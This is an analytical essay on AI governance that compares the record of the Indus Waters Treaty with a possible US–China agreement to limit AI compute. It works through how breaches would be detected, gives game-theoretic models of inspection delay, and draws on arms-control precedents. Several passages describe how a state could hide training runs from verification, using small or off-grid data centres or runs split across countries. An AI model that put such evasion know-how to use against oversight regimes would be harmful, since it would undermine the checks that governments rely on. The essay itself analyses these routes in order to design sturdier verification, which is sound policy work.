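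An outside sponsor clearly mattered in 1965, when the chief minister of Punjab wanted to stop Pakistan's water because of a drought. The Rajya Sabha's *Stoppage of Water Supply to Pakistan Under Indus Waters Treaty* (1965) records the national government's reply that the treaty was in effect a three-party pact with the World Bank, and that India therefore wished to honour it. The irrigation minister told the lower house that India borrowed from the Bank and could not afford to default. He added that withholding India's instalment would not even stop the building of Pakistan's canals, because it covered only about an eighth of what the Bank was spending on them each year. This evidence is unusually direct because a minister was giving his reasons for an unpopular decision. It applies best to the 1960s, since the Bank's construction money ran out long ago and the treaty lasted for decades afterwards.

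The same speech supports a third explanation, that India had to give up little to comply. India had nearly doubled the area it irrigated from the eastern rivers, from 4 million acres to 7.8 million, and expected to reach 12 million. The minister feared that a breach would let Pakistan reopen the whole division of the rivers. Undala Alam's *Questioning the water wars rationale* (2002) similarly argues that both countries cooperated because each needed a secure long-term supply. Compliance required India to give up more as it used up its gains on the eastern rivers and turned to the western ones, where Think Global Health counts 33 Indian hydroelectric projects planned or under construction. Domestic politics made compliance harder still, though the Geneva Water Hub's *Left, Right and Centre* (2026) finds that water became prominent in domestic politics only from 2016. This explanation fits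 the decline in meetings better than any other.

Finally, India may have kept its promises on the western rivers because it had no means of breaking them on a large scale. The abeyance is close to a test of this explanation, because India declared itself free of the treaty and most of the water still reached Pakistan. India had nowhere to store it. The events of 1965 also fit, since water stopped only at Ferozepur and on the Ravi, where Indian engineers could shut the gates. India may instead have feared Pakistan's response, as Pakistan has said that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. It will be easier to tell which explanation is right when India has finished its reservoirs. An opinion article in The Week (2026) called the suspension a political signal more than an immediate weapon, which is fair for now.

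The water kept arriving because India lacked the means to stop it, but India could have stopped the data and the tours on any day since 1960. For most of that time it chose not to, probably because continuing them required little of it. Sending a monthly table of figures gave away little, and India got Pakistan's figures in return. Once ministers saw a political gain in refusing, the commission could offer nothing to outweigh it. The joint teams on the Ganges, which were still measuring in early 2026 despite a bitter quarrel, have a firmer basis because India and Bangladesh both needed the readings to apply that season's formula.

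The table shows how each mechanism on the Indus fared in each crisis. "Unclear" means there is no good public evidence.

| Episode | Commission meetings | Data | Inspection tours | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 war | None for at least seven months; meeting again by 1967 | Unclear | Under way again by 1968 | Interrupted at Ferozepur and on the Ravi |
| 1971 war | None due during the war | Unclear | Continued in later years | No deliveries due |
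| 1999, Kargil | Unclear | Flood data sent, by Pakistan's account | Unclear | No known cut |
| 2001–02 standoff | Met in May 2002 | Exchanged | Requested, not promised | No known cut |
| 2016, Uri | Suspended for about six months | Flood data continued | Jhelum tour already overdue | No known cut |
| 2019, Pulwama | None until March 2021 | Advance flood data had ended | None from February 2019 until the expert's visit in 2024 | No known cut |
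| 2025–26, abeyance | None | Flood alerts only, through diplomats | None | Short restrictions and flushing; most water arrives |

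## Whether the river record supports conclusions about compute

India and Pakistan kept most of their water treaty working for half a century, so it is tempting to conclude that the United States and China could do the same with a compute agreement. That follows only if compute resembles a river in five ways:

1. Each side can observe a breach for itself.
2. A breach pays off slowly.
3. One breach is not decisive.
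4. Both sides go on needing the arrangement.
5. The state controls the facilities.

Specialists have barely examined the comparison between river commissions and compute agreements. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules, and Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws on climate treaties. Research on shared rivers discusses AI as a tool. The Swedish Defence University (2025), for example, describes a study of how AI is beginning to shape water diplomacy.

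Hatz argues that an analogy between very different fields can still be useful, because it is worth knowing that a policy won't transfer. That is true of warnings, but recommending a river practice for compute also requires that the reasons behind the practice apply to compute.

### Observing a breach

Rivers meet this condition well because Pakistan can read its own gauges without India's permission. But a gauge can't show who took the missing water or how deep the outlets in a new dam are.

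Nothing comparable to river water crosses the border from a data centre. Satellites and spies are the closest substitutes, because a state can use both without the other side's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site must be to escape outsiders' notice. The last two columns of the table use the chip speed from the earlier examples.

| H100-type chips | What outsiders can see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
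|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Cooling plant too big for the building | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 290 days |

Satellites can help to check a high limit on compute. In a small test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. But the MIRI draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site that looks like a hotel from above could exceed in a month.

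These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Even a chip with a known owner may be in an unknown building. Electricity use may not reveal a hidden site either. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough power for 100,000 H100s, so a capable state might run a hidden site without using the grid.

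R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that outsiders can't tell a compliant AI research programme from one that breaks a treaty, so the side that honours the deal loses. It adds that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties once limited. The argument is convincing for research on algorithms, which a small team can do in an office, but much less so for large training runs, because inspectors can count chips. But inspectors need access to count them, and a state can withdraw it, as India did with its dams. So each side can observe only very large breaches of a compute agreement on its own.

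### How long cheating can go unnoticed

A repeated game is a model in which two sides face the same choice again and again, so each has future benefits to lose. Suppose that a state earns R in every period in which both sides comply. If it cheats, it earns T per period for the L periods the other side takes to detect the breach. The agreement then collapses for good, and the state earns P per period. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The state values each period at d times the one before, where d is less than 1.

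A state that always complies earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R ÷ (1 − d).

A state that cheats earns T for L periods and P from then on, which comes to

[T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L] ÷ (1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T − d^L × (T − P), or

d^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If d = 0.9, compliance holds when detection takes six periods, because 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53, but fails when it takes seven, because 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48. Compliance is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays secret for six periods and 30.9 if it stays secret for seven.

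A period of one year makes sense for irrigation water. With these payoffs, an upstream state would have to hide a diversion for seven years to gain from cheating, but a downstream gauge would show a large diversion within days.

For AI, a month is more realistic. A government that gives each month 0.9 times the weight of the month before gives its position a year from now a weight of only 0.28. That would be reckless for a water ministry, but it may describe a government that expects this year's lead to be worth little next year. Six months is long enough for two consecutive 90-day training runs. An agreement could therefore deter runs that its inspectors were too slow to stop, because the cheating state would lose the later benefits of mutual restraint.

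This works only while the gain from cheating is modest. With R, P and d unchanged, the longest tolerable delay falls quickly as T rises:

| T (payoff per month from undetected cheating) | Longest delay that still deters |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months |
| 10 | 2 months |
| 20 | 1 month |
| 25 | None |

At T = 10, inspectors would have to discover a 90-day run before it finished. At T = 25, even discovering it after one month would be too late.

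False alarms tighten the requirement further. If a mistaken accusation destroys the agreement in 2% of months, the agreement's future is worth less to both sides, and d in the formula becomes 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. With T = 5, the longest tolerable delay falls from six months to five.

The model also leaves out much of how real states behave. They often restore an agreement after a breach, as India and Pakistan did after 1965, which makes mistakes less damaging but cheating less risky. They usually detect cheating by chance rather than on a fixed date. The formula shows only that compliance can be stable, and cheating is also stable if each side expects the other to cheat from the start.

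### A window that shrinks

The repeated game assumes that cheating takes as long to pay off in the agreement's third year as in its first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. It models two countries that stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The country that is behind may secretly start again. It begins from the same models whenever it cheats, but it has more chips if it starts later, so it takes less time to catch up with the paused leader.

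| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, inspectors must look harder, which raises the cost of inspection until it exceeds what the two countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection would let the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

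Rivals of similar strength have even less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equality usually makes bargaining over rivers easier, but it may make a compute agreement harder to police.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. The window shrinks regardless of those choices, because Gan lets the number of chips grow while holding the models fixed. A limit on new chips would slow the shrinking. On the Indus, the nearest equivalent to the growing number of chips is India's storage, since each new reservoir would let India hold back more water under an unchanged treaty.

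Inspectors have some time to catch a breach, because a training run takes months and the developer still has to test the model and put it to use. But the developer can use snapshots of the model before it is finished, and the most worrying use, speeding up further AI research, doesn't require customers or a public launch.

### Whether one breach is decisive

Pakistan went short of canal water in the autumn of 1965 and could still bargain over deliveries the next year. Water wrongly withheld for a season can ruin a farmer, but it doesn't decide the contest between two states. A finished dam is more serious because it changes the river for decades. The rivers' good record on this point therefore applies mainly to how states operate their works, and less to what they build.

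For AI, the two governments expect more to be at stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, writes that the United States and China each see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. A model trained in breach also stays useful after the other side finds out. To include this, suppose that the cheating state keeps an advantage A in every period after the agreement collapses, so that it earns P + A instead of P. The condition becomes

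d^L ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P − A).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, an advantage of 1 cuts the longest tolerable delay from six periods to three. With an advantage of 2, the threat to end the agreement no longer deters cheating, because the cheating state does as well after the collapse as it would have done by complying. The only remedy then is to stop the run before it produces the advantage.

Gan's figures show how much more a government would have to spend if it could not survive a single breach. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need a detection rate of

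ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 per month,

compared with 0.032 for deterrence alone. In the example, neither country would pay for more than 0.056.

People may well exaggerate how decisive a lead would be. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and a lead that short may not win anything permanent. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that secretly overtakes the paused leader still doesn't win the race, because the leader resumes after 36 months and is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breach is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as attack the leader's computers.

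Nobody knows whether a six-month lead could be decisive. But governments will act on what they fear, and one that believes six months would be decisive won't accept inspections that take that long to find a breach. Fear can also weaken the response to cheating. In a version of Gan's scenario where a race has an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to resume isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. By month 10.4, the shrinking window has made the agreement unworkable again.

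### Whether both sides go on needing it

States can't move away from a shared river, but they can stop taking part in a particular commission. allAfrica reports that Kyrgyzstan, which supplies about a quarter of the region's water, froze its membership of the International Fund for Saving the Aral Sea in 2016 because it felt the fund ignored its interests. Egypt and Sudan froze their participation in the Nile Basin Initiative in 2010, and Sudan returned two years later.

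A compute agreement would mainly provide reassurance, and nothing it produced would be as immediately useful as the joint readings on the Ganges. Governments want reassurance only while they fear an unrestrained rival or the technology itself. Shared fear can motivate an agreement. Before the US–Chinese talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, cited recent incidents and urged both sides to discuss losing control of AI models. It also warned against expecting a treaty from those talks. If an agreement were reached and several years passed without a serious accident, it might look unnecessary, even if it had prevented one.

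New rivals could also undermine a compute agreement, because other countries can build data centres, whereas no new state can appear upstream of India and Pakistan. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Both countries would then have a reason to leave, even if neither had cheated.

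A compute agreement may not need to last as long as a river treaty. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, argues that the aim should be to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than to delay advanced AI forever. This lowers the standard considerably. But a known end date creates a problem. If detection takes six months, a state that starts cheating six months before the end loses nothing, because the agreement ends before anyone can respond. Both sides can foresee this, so the agreement also becomes less secure in the months before that. It would be safer to tie the end to an event whose date nobody can predict, such as agreed progress in controlling AI.

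Negotiators can also give the parties a benefit they would lose if the agreement ended. Gan finds that if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, the agreement in the main example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. The research makes mutual restraint safer without adding to the gains from cheating. Access to chips, as in the earlier payment model, could have a similar effect. Unlike the Ganges, which existed before its treaty, neither benefit exists yet.

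### Who controls the facilities

Government-owned companies run India's large plants on the Chenab, so a minister can order a gate opened. Governments don't always have such direct control. In Mexico, for example, farmers seized a dam. Private companies own dams too, but a private dam stays in one place and its owner needs permission to build it. The International Joint Commission's *Mission and Mandates* explains that the US–Canadian commission may regulate how projects operate as well as approve them. The commission's orders cover a paper company's dams on the St. Croix River, between Maine and New Brunswick.

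Governments have much less direct control over compute than over rivers. Private companies own most of the large American data centres, and the customer who decides what the chips do may live in another country. Suppose a company in one state rents chips in a second state from a provider based in a third. The first government can question the customer, the second can inspect the building and the third can demand the provider's records. If the agreement doesn't say which of them must report the computing job, each can leave it to the others.

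A customer could also split a run between countries. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the customer divides a run of that size equally among data centres in four countries, each government sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Slow connections between the sites would make this inefficient but not impossible. The simplest rule would make each state responsible for every large cluster on its territory, whoever owns or rents it. The state would also have to name the customer so that inspectors could add up the parts of the run. River treaties assign responsibility in the same way. Even when a private farm has taken the water, the downstream state complains to the upstream government.

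Existing proposals address this less than they should. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, of which only two would make compute providers check who their customers are and only one would restrict cloud access for states outside the agreement. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which they say may cause problems before the technical ones do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

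China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more hopeful. It notes that when American governments used tariffs and export controls to pull companies out of China, most rerouted their business instead. But it argues that AI is different because few organisations matter and most have close ties to the state. That is plausible for training the largest models but less so for renting chips, since cloud providers already sell across borders and a customer can change provider much faster than a manufacturer can move a factory.

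Private ownership does help inspectors in one way. To keep a run secret, a company needs engineers who may later work for a competitor to stay quiet, and its suppliers and bankers keep their own records. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A military project with a few hundred carefully chosen staff would be much harder to expose.

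### What arms control covers better

Large secret breaches are rare on rivers, so river commissions have little experience of finding them, while arms control has more. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Their starkest case is Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed more than 50,000 people and made biological weapons until 1991, although the Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans them. The treaty has no inspectors, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

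Inspectors alone are not enough either. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then inspected the sites and found a violation. Insiders provided the first lead in both cases. Whistleblower protection is therefore much more important for compute than one would expect from the river record.

Chemical weapons inspectors also have stronger rights than a river commissioner. If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention accuses another, inspectors can start work within 12 hours, and the accused state can't refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Pakistan, by contrast, waited years for a tour of Kishanganga. A state could still remove some chips in 12 hours, but it couldn't empty a large data centre.

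The chemical treaty is also the better guide for dealing with private industry, because its inspectors visit commercial plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend it as a model for involving AI companies. Governments can still reject inspections to protect proprietary information. That was one reason the United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, although its ambassador also argued that cheats could hide their work at undeclared sites.

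Arms control has not survived hostility any better. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had joint commissions much like those on rivers, in which officials from both states decided by consensus. The commission of the last treaty, New START, stopped meeting after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. As on the Indus, restraint continued after the means of verifying it were lost. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could check as before.

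The larger agencies haven't solved enforcement either. Wasil notes that the IAEA can report a violation but can't punish it, and that the outcome depends on the great powers. Russia shielded Syria at the UN Security Council after Syria used chemical weapons. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. An AI agency with excellent inspectors would have the same weakness if the accused state were the United States or China.

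### What rivers cover better

River commissions have more experience than arms inspectors with activities that nobody wants to ban. A dam operates every day, and states have to agree on how much water it may hold back in a given week. Most uses of AI chips would also stay legal. By contrast, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so a chemical inspector who finds it has usually found a violation. The IAEA is a partial exception because it monitors civilian reactors, with about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But it mainly checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, whereas the Ganges committee divides a continuing benefit, the river's water, between two states.

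Rivers are also a better guide than nuclear agreements to bargaining between unequal states. Hatz reviews an argument that the Soviet Union rejected America's 1946 plan for international control of nuclear technology because it expected the plan to lock in American dominance. On this account, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. If AI rivals had to wait for a similar balance, an agreement might come too late. Upstream and downstream states never reach such a balance, but some have still made agreements by trading water, money or electricity.

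River states have long argued over the same works without giving up the treaty. India and Pakistan, for example, have disputed the Ratle hydroelectric plant since 2012. Arms control treaties also have commissions for disputes, but a serious accusation can go unanswered when both sides must agree. The Indus procedures are slow, but they continue even if one side boycotts them, whereas a boycott under START left no one to decide the dispute.
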